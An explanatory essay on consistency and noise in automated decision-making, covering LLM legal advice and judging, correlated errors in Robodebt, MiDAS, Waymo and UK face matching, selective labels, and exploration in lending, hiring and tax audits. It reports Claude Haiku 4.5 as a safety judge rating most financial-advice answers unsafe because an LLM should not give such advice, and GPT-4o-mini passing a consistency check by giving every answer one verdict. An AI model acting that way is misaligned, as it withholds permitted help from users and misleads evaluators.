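Even if two organisations use different LLMs that each give the same answer every time and ignore irrelevant wording, the two LLMs may give opposite answers.

The clearest example concerns an old argument in contract law about whether a seller may break a contract with one buyer to accept a higher offer from another. Some lawyers see nothing wrong with this if the seller can compensate the first buyer in full and still come out ahead, while others regard it as a broken promise. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, summarises a 2025 experiment with Matthew Krzus that put this choice to five leading AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. The table gives the results for three of them.

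| Model | Advised breach in the baseline case | Change when told to act as the client's attorney | Change when the contract set the damages in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | none | no room to rise |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | −21.0 points | +19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +24.4 points | +18.1 points |

All the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, but they differed over whether a profitable breach was acceptable. On that question, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would have given clients with identical facts opposite advice about 96 per cent of the time. The last column shows that the models were also more willing to break a contract that named a price for doing so, a tendency the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan had already found in people.

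An organisation that used only GPT-5 would not discover this disagreement through a noise audit, because the model's advice in the baseline case never varied. The disagreement is level noise, but it occurs between customers of different AI companies. The outcome now depends on the choice of model instead of on which judge or adviser a person happens to get.

Courts usually assign judges more or less at random so that nobody can pick a favourable one, but a company that wants to break a contract can find out which LLM will approve and consult that one. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose their models and prompts and check important advice on several systems, and that parties who expect to rely on AI name a "model of record" in the contract. The parties would also have to agree on the prompt, since telling the model to act as an attorney moved Claude's and Gemini's answers in opposite directions.

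These results warrant some caution. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software. The experiment tested advice to a client rather than a ruling between two parties, and it used a question on which thoughtful people have disagreed for a century. The companies have since released newer models, and the percentages may not hold for those.

Models also disagree on less philosophical questions. Yagubyan took the majority answer from 50 runs of each of the two small OpenAI models, and the models still agreed on only 22 of 29 pairs, or 76 per cent. Voting removed most of the run-to-run variation, so the remaining disagreement came from lasting differences between the models. Human judges agreed 81 per cent of the time on one well-known set of similar comparisons and 66 per cent on another, though the material was different.

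In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether a chatbot's answers were safe. The models mostly agreed about violent material. On 300 answers about matters such as financial advice and automated decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other models by rating most of the answers unsafe, explaining that an LLM should not give such advice at all. When the researchers translated the answers into five other languages, Haiku's verdicts matched 80 per cent of the time. Those of GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, matched 100 per cent of the time, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict. A judge can therefore pass a consistency test without distinguishing between cases at all.

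Some judges and scholars hoped that LLMs would make legal interpretation more objective by replacing a judge's intuition with evidence about how people use words. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reply that the method highlights how many discretionary decisions go into finding an ordinary meaning. The experiments on wording and on contracts support this argument. A judge who consults an LLM still has to choose the model and phrase the question, and either choice can determine the answer.

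### Following the law every time

With one model and one prompt, LLMs vary less in their decisions than groups of people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less. The comparison favors the models, because repeated runs of a model are more like one judge sentencing the same offender again and again than like 123 judges doing so once. But it is the right comparison for a court system thinking of replacing many judges with one model.

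The study also concludes that LLMs can be more accurate. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, it uses the judges' average as a benchmark, and every model was closer to that average than the judges were. This benchmark favours any steady system because judges measured against their own average have no bias, and all their error is noise. A model that never varies will therefore beat them whenever its distance from the average is smaller than their spread.

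Closeness to the average also doesn't guarantee closeness to the truth, although the study suggests it does. Suppose the judges' sentences average seven years with a standard deviation of three, and a model always gives nine. The model is closer to the average than a typical judge is. If the right sentence is eight years, the model's squared error is 1 and the judges' mean squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. But if the right sentence is three years, the model's squared error is 36 and the judges' mean squared error is 4² + 3² = 25. Only a model that gives almost exactly the judges' average is sure to do better than they do.

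A question with a textbook answer avoids this difficulty. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a lab experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a realistic but invented car accident case. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming has a firm *rule* that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a more flexible *standard*, under which judges apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The choice mattered because one state's law limited the damages. Klerman and Spamann also varied which side was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did.

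In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to LLMs. GPT-5 applied the law correctly in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the 61 judges. Gemini 3 Pro made no errors either, though some other models did. Results from the human experiment were public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the problem may have been in its training data, but a careful reader of the two states' doctrines should also get the answer right.

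A score of 52 per cent could come from judges who decided at random or from judges who were consistent about something other than the law. Because the experiment varied which law was correct, a judge who always awarded full compensation would have followed the law about half the time. There is some sign of the second explanation, as Klerman and Spamann report in their 2021 abstract that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a limit.

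The judges' departures from the law may have been mistakes, or they may have reflected a discretion that judges ought to have. The case for mistakes is strongest in Wyoming, where the rule leaves little to decide. Judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. They still departed from the law under the rule, where no flexible standard allowed it. According to the University of Chicago Law School, some made plain factual or legal errors. Sitting judges normally have law clerks to catch these, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often such errors reach a real judgment.

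One defence of the judges is that their departures from the law may not be errors. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure as an error, but concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. In their earlier war crimes study, Posner and Saran went further and argued that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can set a rule aside when it would have bad results. None of the prompts they tried made GPT-4o do the same. This defence fits the car accident case less well than the war crimes case. Sympathy for one side had no visible effect on the judges' decisions in the car accident case, so they were not tailoring justice to the individuals before them. If they were using discretion, they were more likely acting on a general preference for compensating injured people.

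Comparing judges who received the same version of the case can separate the two readings. There were eight versions, so each went to seven or eight judges. If nearly all the judges who received a version departed from the law in the same direction, they shared a view of what justice required, right or wrong. If they split, the result depended on which judge the parties drew, and the system was noisy even if each judge had a respectable reason. Posner reported in the lecture that the judges' outcomes were inconsistent. This counts against the defence, because legitimate discretion means responding to something in the case, and these judges had the same case.

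A judge can, however, respond to more of the case than the rule does and still be consistent. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to measuring responsiveness and consistency separately. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on invented cases in which the legal rule and a fair result could conflict. The people weighed law against fairness, but their decisions were much noisier than the LLMs'. The LLMs largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice.

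Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. Prompting them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. These three models are no longer the newest, and later ones may balance better, although Posner and Saran's experiments did not show such an improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

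The results suggest that discretion passed from the models to whoever wrote the instruction. A judge can bend a rule in a case where it seems unfair, but someone who tells an LLM to follow the law has decided, before reading any cases, that fairness will count for almost nothing in all of them. Some legal work requires this. Nobody benefits if the choice between Kansas and Nebraska law depends on the judge, and GPT-5 has a better record on that question than the judges do. Katz and Zamir also regard greater consistency as generally a virtue, though they discuss its shortcomings.

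Low noise does not require this rigidity. Goldberg's linear models kept each psychologist's weights but removed the random variation in how the psychologist applied them. In principle, a court could likewise estimate how much weight its judges give fairness on average and apply that weight every time. It would have to state that weight openly, which judges have rarely had to do, and the model would still miss any consideration nobody had thought to include.

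Posner doubts that LLMs can learn the weight from legal texts, because published opinions contain only the "official story" of why judges decide as they do. Judges' real motives, and the pressures from other courts and politics, mostly go unrecorded. An LLM can also write a persuasive opinion, but its stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Posner therefore doubts that AI will replace judges and thinks they will more likely use it behind the scenes. AI could spread first in private arbitration, where providers such as the American Arbitration Association promise faster and much cheaper decisions through their platforms.

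Posner still wants a person to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is an argument about accountability, and it would stand even if the model were right more often. But the comparison with a coin is too favorable to the model in one respect, because coin flips vary, whereas a repeatable LLM would settle every close case of the same kind in the same direction, in every court that used it.

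## When does a consistent system become wrong everywhere at once?

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a month, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so it averages 50 errors a month. If caseworkers decide separately and err for unrelated reasons, the office makes between 30 and 70 errors nearly every month. Now suppose one program makes all the decisions, engineers install a new version every month, and one version in 20 has a fault that makes every answer wrong. The office still averages 50 errors a month, but it makes none in 19 months out of 20 and 1,000 in the other.

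### The arithmetic of shared errors

Most real systems fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe where they fall with the pairwise correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when all the decisions are right or wrong together. If each decision is wrong with probability *q*, learning that one is wrong raises the probability that any other is wrong from *q* to *q* + ρ(1 − *q*).

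To find how much the number of errors varies, count each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. Every decision then has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), and every pair of decisions has a covariance of ρ*q*(1 − *q*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* individual variances plus the covariances of all pairs, counted in both orders. There are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of the number of errors = nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

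For 1,000 decisions with a 5 per cent error rate, the part before the square bracket is 47.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the whole expression.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second decision is wrong if the first is | Standard deviation of the number of errors | Average of the squared number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7 | 2,548 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 23 | 3,022 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 69 | 7,293 |
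| 1 | 100% | 218 | 50,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between errors would be hard to notice in a sample of files, yet across 1,000 decisions it more than triples the standard deviation of the number of errors, because those decisions form almost half a million pairs. When errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from 0.7 per cent of all decisions at 1,000 cases to 0.02 per cent at a million, but at a correlation of 0.1 it stays at about 7 per cent however many cases there are.

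Correlation between errors doesn't matter if harm is proportional to their number. An office that pays $100 in compensation for each mistake pays $5,000 a month on average in every row of the table. Correlation matters when 1,000 errors do more than 20 times the harm of 50. A food bank may be able to feed 50 families whose benefits stopped by mistake, but 1,000 families would empty it. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the last column gives the average harm, and a fully shared fault is about 20 times as harmful as independent mistakes.

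Appeals have a similar limit. Suppose the appeals office can correct 100 errors a month and everyone with a wrong decision appeals. Independent errors practically never exceed that capacity. When the fault is fully shared, the bad month leaves 900 people waiting. On average, 45 of the 50 errors a month go uncorrected at the time, even though the office can correct twice the average number of errors.

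Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, met this problem in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. The requests were not errors, and the same protocol had coped with smaller outages, but passing doubtful cases to a person works only if they do not all arise at once.

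The total number of errors can also stay steady while the same people are harmed each time. Suppose 5 per cent of claimants have irregular earnings and the program is wrong about all of them and nobody else. It then makes about 50 errors in every thousand decisions, and no month looks unusual. If each claimant faces ten decisions a year, the program gives 5 per cent of people ten wrong decisions each. Independent errors at the same rate would give 40 per cent of people at least one wrong decision, but only about one person in 1,000 would get four or more.

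### Robodebt and MiDAS

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals, so the scheme often used *income averaging*, which spreads the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July, when the Australian tax year starts, and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student truthfully reported earning nothing, and so creates a debt. The method does little harm to people with steady pay, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't have it.

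APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an Australian regulator's overview of the public inquiry, says the scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them, who repaid almost A$752 million. The scheme began in 2015, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

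Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to find fraud by looking for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. From October 2013, MiDAS could turn a discrepancy into a finding of fraud without any employee examining the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency also ran the system on six years of old claims, some from 2007. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, and when the state reviewed some of them, 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate applies to findings no person had checked, so it may not hold for all 53,633. The state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings. The agency had also added large fines automatically, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement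 for jobless claimants* describes.

People wrote the rules in both systems rather than training a model on data, so the two cases show what happens once any automatic rule is wrong, but not how often trained models go wrong or which people their errors affect. Both agencies applied a mistake to years of old files, which few departments would have had the staff to do by hand. Both rules would also have passed a noise audit, since the same records always led to the same result. Income averaging was easy to understand, so the obscurity often blamed for machine learning failures cannot explain why it lasted four years.

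### A health score with the wrong target

American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these learned models. The industry estimates that all tools of this type together cover about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

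The developers had trained the model to predict next year's medical costs, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The model learned this difference even though race was not among its inputs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

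The model did well at its assigned task, predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so checking its predictions against costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Because the whole industry had chosen the same target, its tests had the same fault as the model.

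The score determined which patients' files doctors saw. Doctors then made the final choice for most patients and could override the score, but they corrected little of the error. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2 per cent Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

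### Why a repeated error is easier to fix

Defenders of consistent systems have a strong reply, which is that a single system's errors are easier to measure and correct, and the health score is their best example. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem: at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same data and training process but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a test, and the paper describes wider release as a goal, but no training course for thousands of doctors could be guaranteed to produce a correction that large, or one that could be measured so precisely.

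The repair made the system worse at predicting spending. In the researchers' experiments, the top 3 per cent of patients chosen by a cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, compared with 12.1 per cent for those chosen by a model of chronic conditions. The Black share of the group rose from 14.1 per cent under the cost model to 26.7 per cent under the chronic conditions model. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might therefore hesitate to switch, but it can at least see the trade-off.

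Human noise makes the same sort of fault much harder to find. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 30 per cent of claimants with irregular earnings and 20 per cent of everyone else. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor needs about 290 files of each kind and must know the correct decision for every one. With a deterministic program, the auditor can submit one file twice, changing only the pattern of earnings, and attribute any difference in the decision to that change. This test doesn't work as cleanly on people whose decisions vary from day to day, and each caseworker can explain their own mistakes differently.

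In mid-September 2025 Waymo installed software in its driverless cars with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, a task for which it uses machine learning. The cars already had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no trouble around school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reports 3,067 affected vehicles, 100 per cent of which had the defect.

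The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such incidents were becoming more frequent, and every car had new software by 17 November. That took eight weeks, which is too short a time to change the habits of 3,067 human drivers. There were 12 traffic citations and no collisions in that period.

The repair may have been incomplete, though. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry because most of the violations it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry has reached no finding, and Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

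At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. Incidents that look identical on video can therefore need different fixes, and updating the fleet's software corrects only errors caused by the software.

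### Why correction took years

Repeated errors are not always easy to correct, even when there is evidence of them. Robodebt continued beyond its first year or two, although the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that it was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each tribunal decision settled one person's debt and left the rule in force for everyone else. The New Daily (2023) reported that the Royal Commission also heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

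Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. This prevented many people who could have exposed the fault from doing so. When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8 per cent of the time. Tracking this figure would have given the agency a clear warning. Each claimant saw only one letter about one claim, so only the agency could see that the letters were wrong in the same way.

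Both agencies also stood to gain money from the error. Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), and Robodebt existed to recover payments. Neither agency had much reason to look for people it had wrongly charged. Waymo's mistakes, by contrast, led to fines and, within a month of the first known incident, a federal investigation.

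British police had a different reason to keep a fault they knew about. All UK forces use the same face-matching algorithm to compare pictures of unknown people with some 19 million custody photographs in the national police database. They run about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests says that at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. It can also return people who merely look similar. Eastern Eye reports that at a lower setting, the false match rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects.

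Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later they reversed the change because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent and forces complained of losing leads, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Some of those leads must have been false, so the fall overstates what the police lost, but some were presumably real. Changing one number had reduced the bias across the whole country, but the people who controlled that number did not want to lose leads, and most of the harm from the lower threshold fell on others. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard about the bias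 only in late November 2025.

The Home Office defends the algorithm by saying that it decides nothing, because a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is some evidence that the checks work, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. A year later, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectorate also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

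A new rule also does nothing for people the old one has already harmed. In 2020 the Australian government cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, which it could do in one decision because the method itself was at fault. Michigan, by contrast, had to review its fraud findings because some were correct. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state fought them as far as the Michigan Supreme Court before agreeing in 2022 to pay $20 million, as Michigan Public (2022) reports. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 of some 40,000 accused people qualified for a share. That is about $2,500 each before legal fees, more than seven years after most of the false findings.

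In all these cases, somebody could check the system's answer against evidence such as payslips, blood tests or video from a school bus. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant has no such evidence, because nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid.

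## What does a system fail to learn if it always decides the same way?

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, such as repayment or default, and a lender's decisions determine which labels it sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that employers have the same problem, because they see the job performance of only the people they hired.

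Retraining or testing the model on newer loans does not solve this, because the old model chose those loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically mismeasure how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

A pollster who reaches too few young people can give each one's answers more weight, but only if the poll reached some. A system that always applies the same threshold gets no outcomes for people below it, so it has nothing to reweight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections of this kind often fail, even when the data contain everything that influenced the decisions.

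### An unlucky first sample

Suppose a bank's loans are profitable only when the probability of repayment exceeds 0.8. It starts to receive applications from people who work through delivery apps, and 90 per cent of them would repay, though the bank does not know this. It lends to the first ten, and three default. The bank now estimates a repayment rate of 70 per cent and refuses everyone else in the group. Three or more defaults among ten such borrowers would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. If the bank earns $2,000 on a good loan and loses $8,000 on a default, each refusal costs it $1,000 on average. Its records will never show this loss because it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

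The opposite mistake corrects itself. If only 70 per cent of the group would repay but nine of the first ten did, the bank would keep lending, lose an average of $1,000 a loan, and soon see the observed repayment rate fall.

Refusing the group is sensible if the bank considers one loan at a time. Suppose it first thought the repayment rate was equally likely to be 90 or 70 per cent. After seven repayments out of ten, the chance that the rate is 90 per cent is about 18 per cent, so the next loan would lose about $650 on average. But 100 more loans would almost settle which rate is right. They would lose about $65,000 on average, with an 18 per cent chance of showing that the group is worth $1,000 per applicant. That chance is worth an average of $177 for each later applicant, so the trial pays for itself if about 370 more applicants follow.

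Computer scientists study this trade-off as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In the two-armed version, a gambler faces two machines with unknown odds and sees results only from the machine they play. Playing the machine with the better record is exploitation, and playing the other one to learn about it is exploration. A *greedy* player, who only exploits, may have a bad start on the better machine and never play it again.

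An *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) rule makes this less likely by judging each option on an optimistic estimate. A simple version adds 1.96 standard errors to the observed rate. For seven repayments out of ten, that gives

0.70 + 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.98,

which is well above 0.8, so the bank keeps lending. If the rate is still 70 per cent after 100 loans, the bound has fallen to 0.79 and the bank stops, this time with good evidence.

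Nothing in this rule is random, so two people with the same file who apply on the same day get the same answer. Learning requires deliberate exploration, and randomness is only one way to get it. Some kinds of randomness would not help here. If the bank drew its threshold at random between 0.75 and 0.85, it would learn about people just below 0.8 but would never lend to delivery workers it rates at 0.70.

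A UCB rule gives up some consistency over time. The bank may approve an application in March, when it knows little about the group, and reject the same application in June, when it knows more. The rule also favours the less familiar of two applicants with the same estimated rate, and the other applicant could fairly object.

### One shared record or several

If five banks each made their own first loans to delivery workers, they would probably not all be unlucky. This idea underlies an objection to *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against several other objections but call this one "perhaps the most compelling".

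Their simulation has 1,000 rounds. In each round, someone chooses between two options that pay off with fixed but unknown probabilities, and always takes the one with the better record. Everyone sees the same few starting results. Under monoculture, everyone also sees all the later results. Under *polyculture*, where decision-makers use different algorithms, people are split into groups and see only their own group's later results. At the end, an observer pools all the results and names the better option. The observer was wrong more often under monoculture, whatever the size of the starting sample, and under polyculture was wrong less often when there were more groups.

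Hedden and Raghavan also prove that polyculture does better for any two payoff rates, given enough rounds. Greedy choosers eventually settle on one option for good. If a group sharing one record settles on the worse option with probability *p* from a given starting sample, then *k* groups with separate records all do so with probability *pᵏ*. With *p* at 20 per cent and five groups, that is 0.03 per cent. As long as at least one group settles on each option, the pooled results will show which is better. Until someone pools them, on average one of the five groups is stuck with the worse option, and its members have no way of knowing.

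The problem may also be smaller in practice. Hedden and Raghavan note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show users some lower-ranked results to learn about them. A little randomness or variety among users can produce enough exploration without anyone planning it. Two firms cannot employ the same person at once, so firms that share a ranking of candidates still have to try some people they rate lower.

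To check the point about hiring, Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 100 candidates over 200 rounds, and polyculture still did better. However, each firm under polyculture began with its own sample of every candidate's work, while the firms under monoculture shared a single sample, so polyculture began with more information. When they pooled all the samples into one shared model, the firms using it hired better workers than firms under polyculture did and ended up knowing about as much about the candidates. Monoculture did worse in this simulation because it had less information, not because the firms shared a model.

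A shared model could also use a UCB rule, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that its users would want it to. A recruiter looking for the best candidate today gains little from a suggestion that mainly helps later recruiters.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how always hiring the candidate who looks best can harm a whole group even if nobody is prejudiced. In the paper's model, each firm sees the records of all past hires and hires the one candidate with the highest predicted skill. The groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn separately how to interpret each group's qualifications. If the groups are the same size, the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. If one group is smaller, an unlucky early sample can leave firms underestimating it permanently, and the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of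 hires. The paper proposes a subsidy for hiring people from groups with few records, which ends once there is enough data.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule on 88,666 applications to a large American company, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés alone, and 90 per cent of interviews did not lead to a hire.

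The researchers trained a greedy model on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. They then had the model choose interviewees from the next 16 months of applicants. A UCB model started with the same predictions but added a bonus for people whose backgrounds were rare in its data. Both models updated after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
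|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models were far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The greedy model did only slightly better than the UCB model. Exploration had not yet led to better hires, but the comparison shows that the greedy model was passing over many Black and Hispanic applicants who would have done nearly as well. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure. The exploration bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the extra diversity would last only if the newcomers turned out to be good.

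The company never used either model, and "hired" means only that someone received and accepted an offer. Too few workers had performance ratings for the researchers to train a model on those ratings. The models could also learn only from people the recruiters had actually interviewed, which probably slowed the UCB model's learning.

### What variation makes it possible to measure

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because recruiters had turned away many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues made the estimates by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants with similar records. This worked because the recruiters' choices varied enough that every applicant the models picked had some chance of an interview. If the company had used one fixed model since 2016, it would not have interviewed the kinds of people that model rejected, and nobody could have checked whether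 it was right to reject them.

Differences among the recruiters allowed a second check. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants whom strict recruiters passed should have done better in interviews, but they did not. The bail study used differences among judges in a similar way. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the general principle that when one decision-maker refuses someone, another might have accepted them, so the combined records contain outcomes that a single decision-maker's records would lack.

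Level noise, the variation in how strict different recruiters are, is unfair to applicants but useful to anyone evaluating the system, because lenient recruiters accept some people whom strict ones would reject. An organisation that replaces its staff with one model loses this evidence. This is a weak reason to keep noisy staff, though, because they provide no evidence about people whom every recruiter would reject, and the organisation may most need to learn about those people. It can get better evidence by accepting a small random sample of applicants with known probability and deciding all other cases by the same rule.

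The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) aims most of its audits at tax returns that look suspicious, but it also audits about 15,000 a year at random. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS, and their paper, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describes two uses for the random audits. They help to estimate the *tax gap* (the difference between what people owe and what they pay), which was about $441 billion. They also supply the training data for a model that selects which returns to audit.

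Suppose 100 of 1,000 tax returns look suspicious, and audits of all 100 find $500,000 in unpaid tax. Those audits cannot show how much is owed on the other 900. If auditors also check 30 of the 900 at random and find $12,000 in unpaid tax, each of the 30 represents 30 returns, so the estimate for all 900 is $360,000.

Henderson and colleagues used data from random audits between 2006 and 2014 to compare rules for selecting tax returns to audit. A greedy rule did surprisingly well at finding unpaid tax, so an agency that cares only about revenue may need little exploration. But the greedy rule's estimate of total misreporting was badly biased, and even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. The researchers propose drawing most audits at random, with higher odds for riskier returns, and weighting the results to account for those odds. This removes the bias but makes the estimates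 more variable.

The IRS stopped random audits under political pressure after a congressional hearing in 1995 and resumed them about a decade later. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), from an independent office within the IRS, the agency could not update its formulas for choosing which returns to audit during the pause. That probably meant more audits of honest taxpayers and less revenue.

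### Who pays for the experiment

The complaints that ended those audits had some merit. A random audit goes through a return almost line by line, and an honest taxpayer may have to find old documents and pay an accountant, mainly for the benefit of everyone else. The National Taxpayer Advocate calls these people "guinea pigs" and recommends compensating those whose audits change nothing. It also asks Congress to consider waiving any extra tax, interest and penalties from random audits, except in cases of fraud. A 1995 proposal for a tax credit of up to $3,000 failed, and at the end of 2025 the law still provided no compensation.

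Compensating people would not ruin the measurement, but asking for their consent would, because people who cheat would decline. Waiving any additional tax found might make the results more accurate, since people who know they will not owe more have less to hide, but it would also forgive tax that some of them owe.

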